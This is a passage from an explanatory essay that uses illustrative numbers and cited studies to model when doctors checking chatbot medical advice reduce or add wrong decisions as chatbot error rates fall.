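Professionals are also responsible for what they advise. A doctor who misses a drug interaction may have to answer to a regulator or a court, which is a reason to check carefully. The same risk can also make a doctor too cautious. Ordering a scan, or telling a patient to stop a medicine until someone has looked into it, can amount to rejecting correct advice from a chatbot.

It isn't always clear whether the professional or the chatbot is right. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians reviewed clinicians' decisions for errors. Agreement between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.22 to 0.29 depending on the kind of error, which is low if 1 means perfect agreement, as it usually does. If physicians disagree this much about what counts as a mistake, some cases where a professional seems to have wrongly overruled a chatbot will be reasonable differences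 of opinion between doctors.

### What happens as chatbots improve?

The simple model of checking shows why wrongly rejecting correct advice matters more when chatbots make fewer mistakes. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 5% of chatbot advice is wrong instead of 20%, and that the professional still reaches half of cases, catches 80% of wrong advice and rejects 10% of correct advice.

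Out of 100 patients, 5 now have wrong advice. The professional corrects 2 of them but talks 4.75 of the other 95 out of right advice, so wrong decisions rise from 5 to about 7.8. In the earlier example, the same professional lowered them from 20 to 16.

The professional helps only if the errors removed, *ec*, outnumber the errors added, (1 − *e*)*w*. That means the false overruling rate has to be below

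*ec* / (1 − *e*) = (0.05 × 0.8) / 0.95, or about 4.2%.

| Chatbot advice that is wrong | Wrong decisions per 100 after checking | False overruling rate at which checking stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.0 | 20.0% |
| 10% | 10.5 | 8.9% |
| 5% | 7.8 | 4.2% |
| 2% | 6.1 | 1.6% |

Reaching more patients makes the effect larger, whether good or bad, but doesn't change the limit in the last column. If every patient with the 5% chatbot told the professional and believed the reply, wrong decisions would rise to 10.5 in 100. Encouraging disclosure would then backfire unless professionals also became better at recognising right advice.

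These rates would probably change as chatbots improve, though. Once chatbots stop making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to spot, and a doctor who has seen 50 good answers in a row may check the next one less carefully. Both would lower the catch rate. But that doctor might also reject fewer right answers. If the false overruling rate fell to 2%, the professional would again do more good than harm with a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time.

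At a false overruling rate of 10%, a professional who checks the 5% chatbot's advice adds 4.75 errors and removes 2. Checking is worthwhile even then if following wrong advice does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That seems likely for a patient whose chatbot has told her to wait with a possible heart attack, and unlikely for one choosing between two similar hay fever tablets. A professional could therefore do more good by checking only the advice on dangerous questions.

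Whether 5% is realistic depends on what counts as wrong. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians reviewed answers from four chatbots and judged 5% to 13% unsafe, but 22% to 43% problematic in some way. Those models are now old. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) compared three models on breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers, but all three still made major safety errors.

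The relevant error rate is also how often people make the wrong decision after using a chatbot, rather than how often the chatbot is wrong when tested alone. In the Oxford trial, more than half of participants chose the wrong level of care. If half of all decisions were wrong before a professional reviewed them, a professional who corrected 80% of the wrong ones would help as long as they overturned fewer than 80% of the right ones. Better chatbots will leave professionals with much less to correct only if they also help people describe their symptoms and understand the answer.
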